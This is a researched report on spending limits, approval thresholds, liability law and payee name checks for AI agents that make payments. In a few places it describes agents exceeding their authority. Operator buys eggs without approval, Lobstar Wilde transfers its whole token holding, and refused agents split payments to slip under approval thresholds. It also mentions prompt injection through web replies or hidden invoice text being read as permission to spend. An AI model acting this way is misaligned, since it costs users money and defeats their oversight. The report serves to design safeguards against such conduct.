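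In practice the payer gives up control earlier, in step 3. The facilitator never holds the money, as Cloudflare notes in its developer guide, but it now has a signed transfer that it can submit at any time before the expiry time. The standard behind USDC lets a payer cancel an unused authorisation, but the cancellation would have to reach the blockchain before the transfer does, and the payer has perhaps a second to send it. A spending limit therefore has to take effect before the wallet signs.

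The facilitator's checks in step 4 are thorough, but they protect the seller. x402's *Exact Scheme*, the specification for fixed-price payments, has the facilitator confirm the signature, balance, amount, token, chain, and validity period, then simulate the transfer. None of these checks shows whether the user wanted the report. The server supplied the payment address in step 1, so a dishonest server gets paid as reliably as an honest one, before the agent has seen what it bought. fintechpov warns about an agent that pays for live prices and receives stale ones. Because a stale price looks exactly like a fresh one, the agent may pay for thousands of them without any single payment looking wrong. A daily limit caps that waste, and fintechpov also proposes that the software check what each seller delivered before paying it again.

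An agent can also pay twice when it retries a call. If the connection drops just after step 6 and the agent starts again from step 1, the wallet signs a second authorisation and both payments settle. Each authorisation contains a one-time number, and the facilitator rejects a number that has already been used. This stops anyone from collecting twice on one signature, but the second authorisation has a new number. Coinbase offers an optional extension that lets servers recognise a repeated call, but a buyer cannot assume that the seller uses it.

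x402 also has a scheme called "upto", for services whose price depends on use. The agent authorises a maximum and the seller charges for what the agent consumed. Since the payer does not set the final charge, a cautious limit should count the whole maximum as spent until the real figure arrives.

### Limits in AgentCore and in smart-contract wallets

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, sells a service that checks a spending limit just before signing an agent's payment. AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) announced its full release in August. A developer opens a payment session for an agent, with a maximum spend and an expiry time. When the agent requests a payment, AgentCore signs it only if it fits within the remaining budget. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* explains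 that this check is kept outside the model because a model may mistake a web page's reply for permission to spend, or repeat a payment after an unexpected retry. Prompt injection cannot raise the cap, though an attacker who controls the agent can still spend up to it.

The same article describes two other safeguards. AWS supplies separate access roles for setting budgets and making payments, and no role can do both, so an agent that holds only the payment role cannot raise its own budget. The user also funds a wallet at Coinbase or Privy (a wallet company that Stripe owns) and then separately gives the agent permission to spend from it. The agent never sees the user's card or bank details, and the user can withdraw the permission or the money at any time.

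A developer can still leave an agent able to spend large sums. According to AWS's *Create a payment session*, only the expiry time is compulsory, and the spending budget is optional. Any budget applies to a session rather than a day, and sessions can last from 15 minutes to eight hours. With the $100 cap in AWS's example, an agent could spend $900 over three days in nine eight-hour sessions, or $28,800 in 288 sessions of 15 minutes. A developer who wants a daily limit has to restrict how often anything can open a new session, or keep little money in the wallet.

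AWS's *ProcessPayment*, the reference page for the payment command, lists the request number that prevents double payment as optional too. The command can report only one status, that AgentCore has generated a proof of payment. The agent therefore knows that it has signed but not whether the seller has collected, and this uncertainty leads to a second attempt.

Smart-contract wallets put the limit on the blockchain itself. Such a wallet is a program stored on the blockchain that can check each instruction against its owner's rules before any tokens move, whereas an ordinary wallet sends whatever its key signs. Davidovic and Tourpe point to two Ethereum standards for building them. ERC-4337, launched in 2023, supports wallets of this type. ERC-6900 covers add-on modules, which can limit amounts, slow spending, restrict recipients or require approval. Nevermined, a company that sells payment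 software for agents, combines such wallets with session keys in its *x402 Smart Accounts Extension*. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a session key, which is a secondary key that the owner can restrict and let expire.

The blockchain enforces the rules of a smart-contract wallet, so a thief who takes over the computer running the agent would not get past them. That makes the wallet a better place to set a limit than the agent's own software. But a flaw in the wallet program puts everything the wallet holds at risk, and no bank backs those funds.

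### Which control would have stopped the Lobstar Wilde transfer

Lobstar Wilde tried to give away about $300 but sent 52 million LOBSTAR tokens. A $500 limit per payment would have stopped the transfer at any valuation of the tokens, including the roughly $40,000 that the recipient got for them. But a limit that Pash had set in dollars or SOL might not have counted LOBSTAR, which strangers created after he had funded the wallet. For a new token with no dependable price, the safe rule is to refuse any transfer until the owner has set a limit for that token.

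Prefunding would not have helped, because it limits only what the owner puts into the wallet. Pash had in a sense tried it by giving the agent $50,000, and he might reasonably have taken that as the most he could lose. But the tokens that the agent gave away came from other people. According to pashpashpash, trading fees were also flowing into the wallet, which held more than $300,000 at the end of the day the agent gave the tokens away. To limit what the agent can send, the owner should give it a key that works only for assets the owner has listed.

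An approved-payee list would have blocked the transfer, but also every other gift, because the agent gave money to strangers. An expiry time or a request number would have made no difference to a single, prompt payment. Requiring Pash's approval would probably have worked if the message on his phone had shown the number of tokens and that this was the agent's entire holding. The per-payment limit fits this case best because it would have stopped this transfer and let the $300 gifts continue without Pash's involvement.

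### When a person should decide

A fixed limit blocks large payments even when they are correct, so someone must be able to approve exceptions. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend setting thresholds that trigger human approval for high-value and high-risk payments. Under Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, which they cite, organisations should likewise define the checkpoints at which a person must approve. Mao and colleagues sort financial agents into four levels of autonomy. Agents at the lowest level only advise. Combining limits with human approval corresponds to the second level, where agents make routine payments within strict limits and people approve the exceptions. At the third level, people review the agents' work from time to time, and at the highest, agents receive only general goals.

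If approval is required only for single payments above $200, an agent can pay a $950 bill without approval by splitting it into five payments of $190. It might do this without intending to evade the rule, because a model that is refused will often look for another way to finish the task. The threshold should therefore also apply to the running total for each payee.

The amount alone is also a poor guide to risk. fintechpov argues that the software should check whether the payer could undo each payment, at what cost and how fast, and should demand more evidence when undoing it would be harder, slower or more expensive. A user might let an agent spend, without asking, $200 by card, $50 by instant transfer to a new payee, and $10 in stablecoin to an address it has never paid before. These figures are illustrative, and fintechpov concedes that setting them is a business decision that no formula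 will settle. Classifying a payment correctly is also harder than it looks. A card purchase seems reversible, but an agent's bad choice is not grounds for a chargeback.

When the destination is in doubt, the agent can send a small payment first. Before paying a supplier $20,000, it sends $1, and someone at the paying firm calls the supplier, on a phone number the firm already had, to check that the dollar arrived. Once the supplier confirms, the agent sends the remaining $19,999 to the same address, on the same chain and in the same token. This would catch the wrong-blockchain error that an approved-payee list misses. It would not have caught Lobstar Wilde's error, because the test checks the destination but not the amount. It also fails if the phone number came from a fraudster's email, because the fraudster will confirm that the dollar arrived.

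EU law already ties approval to the details of a payment. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally use two independent proofs, such as a phone and a fingerprint, to authenticate a customer who starts an electronic payment. For online payments, technical standards that have applied since September 2019 also require "dynamic linking", which means that the customer must see the amount and the payee, and the resulting authentication code must work only for that amount and payee.

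The rule suits an agent that prepares a payment and then waits for its user, but it fits badly with one that buys while the user sleeps, because the user cannot authenticate a price before it is set. Banks may skip the check in some cases, including online payments of up to €30 (within a cumulative limit), payments to anyone on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. European lawmakers wrote these exemptions for people, but they amount to a small spending limit and an approved-payee list. When someone pays in stablecoin from a wallet that only she controls, there is no bank to apply the check or the limits.

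### When current agents ask before paying

When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched agents that use a web browser, each company said its agent would ask for permission before making a purchase. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome that August, and Google launched the browsing agent in Chrome in January 2026. The companies revise these products often, so the details may have changed. OpenAI had also designed its earlier agent, Operator, to ask before making a purchase, but Operator bought eggs without asking.

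Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes how customers approve an agent's purchases through Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. The agent requests permission to spend a particular sum at a particular seller, and Link issues a single-use credential only after the customer approves. Approval requires a fingerprint or face scan, not a password, to ensure that a person is approving. Nous Research's *Stripe Link CLI Skill*, which connects an agent called Hermes to the wallet, warns that Hermes cannot approve its own spending. With this design, the egg purchase would have failed at the checkout if Operator had no other card to use, because an agent that doesn't ask for approval receives no credential.

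In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Stripe says it plans to let customers set spending limits and choose when an agent may pay without asking, rather than have them approve every payment. With AgentCore, once a user has funded a wallet and delegated it to an agent, the agent can already pay without further approval until it reaches the spending limit or the session ends.

### Whether approval defeats the purpose

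People hand purchases to an agent so that they can stop thinking about them, and every request for approval gives some of that work back. This objection is plainly right for small payments. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* puts typical payments at under $1, and often at fractions of a cent. An agent that pays once a minute would send its user 1,440 requests a day. For someone who earns $20 an hour, ten seconds of attention is worth more than the five-cent price of the market report above. Waiting for approval also delays purchases. If an agent finds cheap shoes at three in the morning, the price may go back up before its user wakes up to approve them.

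A threshold resolves most of this. If the daily limit is $1,000 and only payments above $200 need approval, the five-cent reports and the shoes go through without it, and the user is asked only about the rare payment that could cause a serious loss. For that payment, a few hours' wait usually costs a known, modest sum, such as a missed discount, while a wrong transfer could lose the full amount. Asking for approval too often would also make it less effective, since someone who taps "approve" forty times a day will probably stop reading the requests.

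The objection still holds where payments are large, urgent and final. A company treasurer may use an agent to move cash between accounts so that each can meet its obligations during the day, or to hedge against changes in exchange rates. Davidovic and Tourpe acknowledge that waiting for a person can leave the firm short of cash when it needs it, or make the hedge less effective. They add that human review works poorly when many things go wrong within a short time. For this work, people have to set limits and lists of permitted accounts in advance, and keep a way to stop the agent. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend a stop that works in stages and at several points, because an attacker could use a single switch to halt every payment at once.

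Some finance managers would skip most of these safeguards and budget for agents' errors as a predictable expense, like card fraud. fintechpov replies that such budgets work when losses are independent and average out. An agent's errors may not be independent, because one wrong supplier address in its records can misdirect every later payment to that supplier. A firm can lose a year's allowance before anyone checks. A manager who budgets $50,000 for agents' errors still needs a control that stops the agents when losses reach that amount.

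## The view that firms should bear the loss

The third view is that the company best placed to prevent an error should pay for it, whether that is the AI provider, the bank or the merchant. Unlike a finance manager who budgets for agents' errors, most people who connect an agent to a card or a bank account have not chosen to carry that risk, and one mistaken payment could cost them a month's rent.

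### The argument for making firms pay

A user cannot inspect the model behind her agent, and she will rarely make enough payments to learn how often it misreads an amount or whether last week's update made it worse. The provider can look for errors across all its customers' payments. Suppose, for illustration, that its agents make 10 million payments a month and one in 50,000 overpays by $900. Those 200 errors would cost users $180,000 a month in total, though almost every user would lose nothing. If the provider had to refund the money, a $500,000 repair would pay for itself within three months, but if users carry the losses, the provider's only reason to make the repair is its reputation.

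Consumer groups made a similar complaint about digital finance before agents were common. Reynolds Hand (2026), testifying to Congress for Consumer Reports, argued that firms often keep the benefits of speed while consumers bear the errors and fraud losses.

Congress set a precedent in 1978, when electronic payments were as new as agent purchases are today, by limiting consumers' liability for unauthorised transactions. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for American retail banks, says in its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that those limits gave people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to cards and transfers. The card networks later went further than the law and removed cardholders' liability for unauthorised payments, because they wanted hesitant customers to use cards. AI companies that want people to trust an agent with money have the same reason to offer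 refunds.

It is harder to decide which firm should pay than to say that firms should. A bank can hold an unusual payment, but PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that it may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The AI provider has the instruction and built the software that misread it, so it is the obvious firm to bear the loss from that kind of error. But losses do not always fall on the obvious firm. Constantine Cannon's *Payments News Update* (2025), a law firm's digest, cites Federal Reserve figures showing that merchants bore 49.9 per cent of debit card fraud losses in 2023, up from 46.9 per cent in 2021, while the banks' share fell from 33.4 to 28.3 per cent. A rule that "firms" should pay could leave the loss with a merchant that had no part in the error.

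### The argument for leaving the loss with the user

The user decides whether and what to delegate and how much money the agent can access, and she keeps the time and money it saves. If someone else refunds every mistake, she has less reason to set a limit or read an approval screen. She could also blame the agent for a purchase she regrets, or have it pay a friend and report the payment as an error. Providers would have to recover these costs. A $900 refund equals 45 months of payments on a $20 monthly subscription, so a provider might raise its prices or refuse to let agents pay anyone new.

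American agency law offers some support for this position. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of that law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, the user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty tool. On that reasoning, if an AI agent adds an extra zero to a payment, the user is as responsible as if she had typed it herself. The comparison has limits, because the maker of a faulty tool can also owe compensation, and the *Restatement* was written long before software could choose its own payees.

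Banks resist paying for losses that they did not cause. America's Credit Unions' *Today* describes a letter in which the credit unions' trade body urged the House Financial Services Committee, before a hearing on payments, to address fraud without shifting liability to financial institutions. In July 2026, the committee's Republican majority backed giving banks more time before they release funds, but declined to make them cover scams in which the customer authorised the payment (Pape, 2026, *GOP fraud plan*). Both were responding to fraud in general, but a bank has even less information about what went wrong when the deceived party is an agent running on another company's computers.

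### The argument for keeping each payment system's rules

A third option is to assign the loss under the card, transfer or blockchain rules that would apply if a person had paid. Banks and merchants know these rules, and courts have spent decades interpreting them. A separate law for agents would also require banks to tell whether a person or a program sent each instruction, which they often cannot do. The Electronic Transactions Association, a trade body for payment companies, favours relying on existing federal law in its *ETA 2026 Federal Policy Priorities* (2026), but also calls for a "balanced liability framework" for those who develop and deploy AI.

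The rules differ widely between payment systems, and the agent may choose which system to use. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that an agent looking for the lowest price may send a payment over a newer system with fewer protections, and names x402 as one that may lack them. A user could then lose her right to dispute a charge because her agent chose a system that was 2 per cent cheaper.

### An agent told to spend $100 sends $1,000

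Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a wedding photographer a $100 deposit, and the agent misplaces a decimal point and sends $1,000. The photographer generally has no right to keep money paid by mistake, so if she is honest and solvent, the user should get $900 back. Payment law matters most when she has spent the money or disappeared.

She might also reply that the agent agreed to a $1,000 deposit. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software acting for each side can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The act lets an individual undo some mistakes made when dealing with another party's software, such as ordering ten of something instead of one. It was not written for cases in which the individual's own software makes the mistake.

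### US credit cards

If the agent paid by credit card, the Truth in Lending Act and its implementing rules, Regulation Z, limit the user's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The card issuer has to prove authority.

Actual authority is the permission the user gave, which here was for $100. Apparent authority is the permission her conduct led others to believe she had given. By handing over her card details, she arguably led the photographer to believe that the agent could spend up to the card's credit limit.

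In 1978, an Alabama appeals court decided a closely similar case involving a human spender, *Martin v. American Express*. Martin lent his card to a business associate and, by his own account, told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that Martin had authorised the use of the card by lending it voluntarily, and that he owed the full amount. A court that followed this reasoning would hold the user responsible for the photographer's extra $900.

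But Martin's associate was a person, and software may not be able to hold authority in its own right. If it can't, a court could treat the payment as the user's own act and hold her liable. Or it could treat the AI provider as the party using the card, and ask whether the provider was authorized to spend only up to $100. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the legal position "at best, unclear".

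The benefit test creates another problem. The association cites a Connecticut case in which a cardholder accepted $25 a month to let someone else use his account, so he could not call the charges unauthorised. If the photographer credits the extra $900 towards the final bill, the issuer could argue that the user has benefited too.

### US debit cards and personal transfers

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from personal accounts. When someone steals a card or password, the customer is liable for at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and $500 if she takes longer. If she does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it, there is no limit on her liability for later ones. Here too, the bank must prove that a payment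 was authorised.

These limits may not help in the photographer case because of an exception for access devices, meaning cards, codes and other means of reaching an account. Under the regulation's official commentary, a customer who gives someone an access device is fully liable for transfers that exceed the permission she gave, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. On a plain reading, the user who gave her agent her bank login bears the whole $900, and calling the bank afterwards protects her only against later transfers.

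Lawyers disagree about whether the exception covers AI agents. The commentary refers to people, such as a relative or a colleague, rather than programs. The form of access may also matter. A password gives the agent access to the whole account, while a single-use token capped at $100 does not let it send more. If a $1,000 payment goes through on such a token, whoever accepted it is at fault. The exception does not apply to a thief who obtained the access device through fraud, but it is unclear whether this covers prompt injection. Someone who hides text in an invoice deceives the software that holds the device without ever obtaining the device himself.

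Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook*, a law firm's guide for developers, also cites Regulation E's duties for companies that provide transfers without holding the customer's account. Such a company must itself comply with the regulation if it issues its own access device and has no agreement with the customer's bank. An AI provider that issued payment credentials without such an agreement could therefore owe refunds directly, but only for payments that count as unauthorised.

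The law protects people less when a fraudster has persuaded them to pay. Rust's *Statement for the Record* (2026), written for the Consumer Federation of America, describes the protection for scam victims as thin at best. If the agent paid the photographer in stablecoin, it is uncertain whether Regulation E would apply.

### US business transfers

Suppose a wedding planning company's agent makes the same mistake from a business account. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs business wire transfers and certain instant payments. Banks and their business customers usually agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment binds the company even if nobody there authorised it. The company can avoid being bound by proving that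 the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access from a source it controlled. This will rarely help a company that gave the agent its access.

Two other provisions could shift the $900 loss to the bank. Article 4A generally requires the bank to follow a written agreement or instruction that restricts which payments it may accept. The company also does not owe the excess if the two sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, such as a phone call before any payment above $500, and the company can show that it followed the procedure and that the bank would have caught the error by following it too. A limit agreed with the bank is therefore legally binding on the bank, unlike the $100 in the agent's instructions.

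A wrong account number is harder to recover from. If the agent enters the photographer's name with a stranger's account number, the receiving bank may rely on the number alone, unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people. It has no duty to compare them. The company normally still has to pay its own bank, as long as that bank had warned it that the money might be sent based on the number alone. Standard account agreements include this warning.

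In 2018, fraudsters posing as a supplier emailed Studco Building Systems new bank details, and Studco sent them more than $550,000. Software at the credit union that received the money flagged that the payee's name did not match the account, but nobody looked at the warnings. A trial court ordered the credit union to pay, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2025 because the credit union had not actually known about the mismatch. A company whose agent follows a doctored invoice could expect the same result.

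### UK and EU payments

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU directive behind them, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and can make the customer bear no more than £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU. The bank has to prove that the payment was authorised, and a record showing that someone used the customer's credentials is not necessarily enough.

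If the deposit is in pounds, the user would argue that she consented to pay £100, not £1,000. The bank would reply that they had agreed she would give consent with a login and a code, and that it received both. If she approved the £1,000 on her phone without noticing the extra zero, the bank has a much stronger case. If the agent logged in with her password, the bank may also argue that she broke her duty to keep it safe. A customer who breaks that duty intentionally or through gross negligence can lose the whole sum.

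Under European law, an AI provider that starts payments from customers' bank accounts as a business may be a payment initiation service, which needs a licence. When such a service is responsible for an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and the service must then compensate the bank. This passes the loss to the firm that gave the faulty instruction, but the rule may not cover an agent that only enters a saved card number at a shop's checkout.

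An incorrect account number is treated much as it is under Article 4A. A bank that pays the account number on the order has carried out the order correctly and need only make reasonable efforts to recover the money. However, EU banks can now be liable when a required payee name check fails. Britain's reimbursement duty for authorised push payment (APP) fraud would not cover the photographer's deposit, because the payment involved no deception.

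### What providers' contracts add

If the law leaves the user with the loss, she can still try to claim it from the company that supplied the agent, but the company's terms of service usually limit such claims. OpenAI's consumer terms for American users, in the version that took effect in December 2024, limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If she paid $20 a month, she could recover at most $240 of her $900, and she would first have to show that OpenAI was liable. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 used the same $100 floor but counted only six months of payments, so her limit would be $120. Coinbase, a wallet provider, has long told customers that it cannot reverse cryptocurrency transfers once they have gone to the network.

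These terms cannot remove a bank customer's rights under Regulation E, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers waive those rights. British law also limits how far a company can exclude liability to consumers for careless service. In the United States, the lawyers, bankers and consumer advocates at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that many people would sue over small sums, since legal fees could be substantial and most online services require private arbitration and rule out class actions. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a payment to the wrong person.

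### Positions in late 2026

Jim Johnson, president of banking at FIS, was one of five witnesses at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 December 2026, according to *Full Committee*, the committee Democrats' official page for the hearing. PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026) reported that FIS, which supplies software and payment services to banks, told lawmakers to look to existing payment rules when an agent makes a purchase that its customer did not authorise. Those rules may leave much of the photographer loss with the user, so the position would cost FIS's bank clients little.

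At the November conference of The Clearing House, which runs several American payment systems and is owned by large banks, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The same rule would then apply to the photographer's customer whether her agent had used a credit card, a debit card or a stablecoin.

Banks do not treat the law as settled. *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) reports that Foster asked in June what happens legally when an agent makes an unauthorised payment. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, replied that Congress and regulators should consider the question carefully. The Consumer Bankers Association expects no quick legislation and suggests that the industry write private rules binding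 AI developers as well as banks and merchants, much as the card networks did for cards.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates payment firms. Rusu (2026), the FCA's chief data officer, said in an April speech, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, that purchases by agents require a fundamentally new approach. By October the FCA was planning a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). PYMNTS's *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity* (2026) reported that in November the FCA updated its guidance for companies whose agents may already be offering regulated financial services. The guidance could affect who pays for a mistake, because a provider that needs a licence to initiate payments also takes on a licensed firm's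 liabilities.

The most detailed American proposal is the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July and which went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It would let people appoint a "custodial user agent", which, as Luitel explains, must act for its user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, keep real-time records, follow the user's instructions and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and no contract could waive these duties.

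Sending $1,000 when told to send $100 looks like a breach of those duties, and a provider could face civil penalties for it. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not allocate the loss among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers, or settle when an agent can legally bind its user. The firm also gives a harder example, in which a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than she expected. She stated no price limit, so a record of her instructions would not show that the agent had broken one.

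The bill also assumes that agents will reach shops and other platforms through a separate connection, which a platform could close to a dangerous agent. It does not address agents like Operator that shop through a web browser with the user's own accounts.

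## Does checking the payee's name prevent wrong payments?

Studco could not recover its money because the law let the receiving credit union rely on the account number and ignore the payee's name. A payee name check compares the name with the account number before the payer authorises the transfer, so a mistake can be corrected before any money moves. Britain launched its version, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. Australian banks began introducing a similar check in July 2025, and banks in the euro area have had to offer Verification of Payee since 9 October 2025. The US Federal Reserve introduced a similar tool for financial institutions in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026). Some of the software that businesses use to start payments is also beginning to include these checks, and an agent could use them there.

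### How the check works

Suppose a firm's agent has to send €4,000 by bank transfer to an Irish supplier, Larch Joinery Ltd. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), the check runs as follows:

1. The agent gives the firm's bank the supplier's name and account number.
2. The firm's bank immediately sends both to the bank that holds the account.
3. That bank compares the name with its own records and returns an answer.
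4. The firm's bank passes the answer on, with a warning if the names differ.
5. The firm, or the agent acting for it, authorises the transfer, corrects the details or cancels.

A name check with the supplier's bank can have four results. "Match" means the name fits the account. "Close match" means it nearly fits, and the payer is shown the name on the account. "No match" means it doesn't fit, and the payer sees only a warning that the money might go to somebody else, not the name on the account. "Verification not possible" may mean that the supplier's bank doesn't support the check or took too long to reply, according to *What do Match, Close Match, No Match or ‘Check Unavailable’ mean?*, a help page from the British payment firm Tide.

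European account numbers contain two check digits, which catch most typing errors. The name check also helps catch a valid number that belongs to the wrong person, such as an old supplier with a similar name, but it does not detect a wrong amount.

The check is also only advisory. Under EU law, banks must let payers authorise a transfer whatever the result, so an agent with permission to authorise payments can go ahead after a "no match".

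### Why correct payments set off warnings

Larch Joinery Ltd might trade as Larch Kitchens and print only that name on its invoices. If its bank has recorded only the registered name, an agent that copies the name from the invoice will get a warning even though the account is correct. *A match made in heaven?*, a 2025 note from the Euro Banking Association, an industry body, describes this problem and several like it. Branches with different names may share one account. A company that collects money for others has its own name on the account. Long names can also fail, because the check accepts 140 characters but the transfer accepts only 70, and software may cut a name short.

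The payee's bank chooses its own rules for comparing names, so "ABC Ltd" and "ABC Limited" may match at one bank and not at another. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) says the bank treats differences in punctuation, word order or company suffix as a close match. In Germany, the national federation of consumer organisations complains that banks compare exact strings of characters, so a missing middle name or a misplaced hyphen causes a false alarm, according to a newspaper report, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Empfängerüberprüfung beim Banking* (October 2026). The report also cites a representative survey in which 58 per cent of people who had received at least one warning in the previous six months were getting one on roughly one in four transfers or more.

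Early figures from Luxembourg also show many warnings. *Verification of Payee* (2025), published by the country's bankers' association, ABBL, seven weeks after the launch, reports that 60 per cent of checks found a match, 19 per cent a close match and 14 per cent no match, while 7 per cent could not be completed. Swan, a European payment firm, had almost the same results on its customers' outgoing transfers after a month. It is very unlikely that 14 per cent of transfers were going to the wrong account.

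Most of those warnings probably came from poor matching. LUXHUB, which sells a checking platform to banks, reports that matches and close matches together passed 90 per cent in December 2025, after banks improved their customer data and the company adjusted its matching rules. Better name data would not have removed the earlier warnings if most of them had concerned wrong accounts. LUXHUB's clients are only part of Luxembourg's banking sector, however, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

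The EU regulation allows a bank to let payers identify a company by its tax number or another unique identifier instead of its name. The payee's bank then compares the identifier with its own records. An agent can copy a tax number from a supplier file as easily as a name, and using the number avoids mismatches caused by trading names or hyphens. The option works only if both banks support it.

### Who pays when the check fails, and who can skip it

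If the firm's bank runs the check properly and warns of a mismatch, but the firm pays anyway, the firm bears the loss. If the bank fails to run the check and the €4,000 reaches a stranger as a result, the bank must refund it without delay. The firm's bank must also refund the money if the payee's bank was at fault, for example by wrongly reporting a match, but can then claim compensation from that bank. The European Payments Council, the banking industry body that writes the rules for euro transfers, provides templates that banks can use for inquiries and refund requests in these cases in its *Guidelines to support an optional exchange of data sets* (2026).

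These rules may encourage a payee's bank to report false mismatches. The bank could owe €4,000 if it wrongly reports a match, but it owes nothing for wrongly reporting a mismatch, which only annoys another bank's customer.

Article 5c of the regulation has a separate rule for payment initiation services, which may include some AI providers. If such a service supplies the payee's name or account number itself, it must ensure that the information is correct. If it fails and the money goes to the wrong account, it must compensate the customer's bank for the refund. An AI provider that counts as a payment initiation service could therefore be liable for an account number that its agent invented. The rule would not help a customer whose agent typed the number into her own online banking.

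The regulation does not specify what happens when only software receives a warning. If an agent using the firm's credentials gets a "no match" and pays anyway, the bank will probably argue that it warned its customer. The firm would then lose its claim to a refund, even though no employee saw the warning.

Businesses, but not consumers, may opt out of the check when they submit several payments as a package, and may opt back in at any time. Opting out suits a payroll department that pays the same 500 people each month. It is less suitable for an agent that collects forty supplier invoices and pays them together, because each payment would be checked if submitted separately. A firm that opts out should at least run the check whenever the agent adds a supplier or changes an account number.

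*The EU instant payments regulation and payment packages*, a legal article, argues that when a batch of payments is checked, the customer should authenticate it only after the check, with a code tied to the total and the chosen payees. If an agent could change the list after that point, neither the check nor the authentication would cover the new payee.

### Evidence on honest mistakes

None of the published results comes from a randomised trial. The best evidence on mistakes is a before-and-after comparison from the operator of Britain's Faster Payments system. British banks have a procedure for recovering payments that customers send to the wrong account, and the operator reports that claims in the "incorrect account" category have fallen by 59 per cent since Confirmation of Payee began. The figure is based on claims as a proportion of all Faster Payments, which adjusts for growth in the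 number of payments.

The fall is large enough that the check probably explains at least part of it, but the comparison has no control group. Banking apps changed over the same years, and customers may have made more of their payments to people they had already saved. Either change would reduce the rate of mistakes even without a name check. The figure also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed or reported. A control group is now hard to find in Britain because the Payment Systems Regulator says the check covers more than 99 per cent of Faster Payments, with over 2 million checks a day.

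In a smaller comparison, Green and Abbott (2025) report in *ScotPayments*, a Scottish Government blog post, that one Scottish public body had no returned payments between August and December 2024, after it started checking all new payee details. It had some in the same months of 2023, but they do not say how many. Returned payments come back to the payer, often because the account did not exist, so this result shows less wasted staff time, not less lost money. Across all the Scottish users in 2025, about 10 per cent of checks gave "no match", and 12 per cent of those were for accounts that did not exist. The more expensive mistakes are among the "no match" accounts that did exist, but Green and Abbott do not report how many of those were wrong.

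The largest claims come from SurePay, a Dutch company that has supplied name checks since 2016. In about 2021, it said it had carried out 3.5 billion checks. FF News' *SurePay Experiences Tremendous Growth Over the Past 12 Months* reports that 5 per cent produced a mismatch warning and 14 per cent a suggested name. The company credits the service with a 67 per cent fall in misdirected payments and an 81 per cent fall in fraud. It has a commercial interest in both figures and gives no starting date, comparison group or definition for either. The 67 per cent figure is more plausible because it is close to the British result, but the similarity does not show how much of either fall the check caused.

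Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, runs a service that checks payees' names for banks in several countries. Its *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports 57.4 million requests between October 2025 and the end of February 2026, but does not break them down by result. The bank bases its claim of practical benefits on a survey, in which 68 per cent of the population had noticed the check. Half of those, about a third of the population, said that this or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. Some of them may have counted any warning as a prevented mistake, even one about a missing hyphen.

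The European Payments Council is well placed to publish Europe-wide results, but so far its updates mainly count participants. Its *Status Update on SCT Inst Scheme, QR-Code Standardisation and VOP Scheme* (2025) reports that the launch went better than expected, with a few "teething problems". Its *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026) counts 2,768 participating payment providers in April 2026. Neither gives the share of checks that returned each answer or the number of wrong payments before and after the launch.

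### Evidence on fraud

The check works against a common fraud in which a criminal sends an invoice with a real supplier's name but the criminal's own account number. Latvijas Banka gives this as its main example. The payer enters the supplier's name, the criminal's bank finds a different name on the account, and the payer sees a warning.

Checking the payee's name does not help when the account name fits the criminal's story. Someone who advertises a car that does not exist can ask for payment to an account in his own name, and the buyer will see a match. A criminal running a fake shop can open an account in the shop's name. A criminal can also explain a mismatch warning in advance by telling the victim that the supplier has moved its collections to a partner company.

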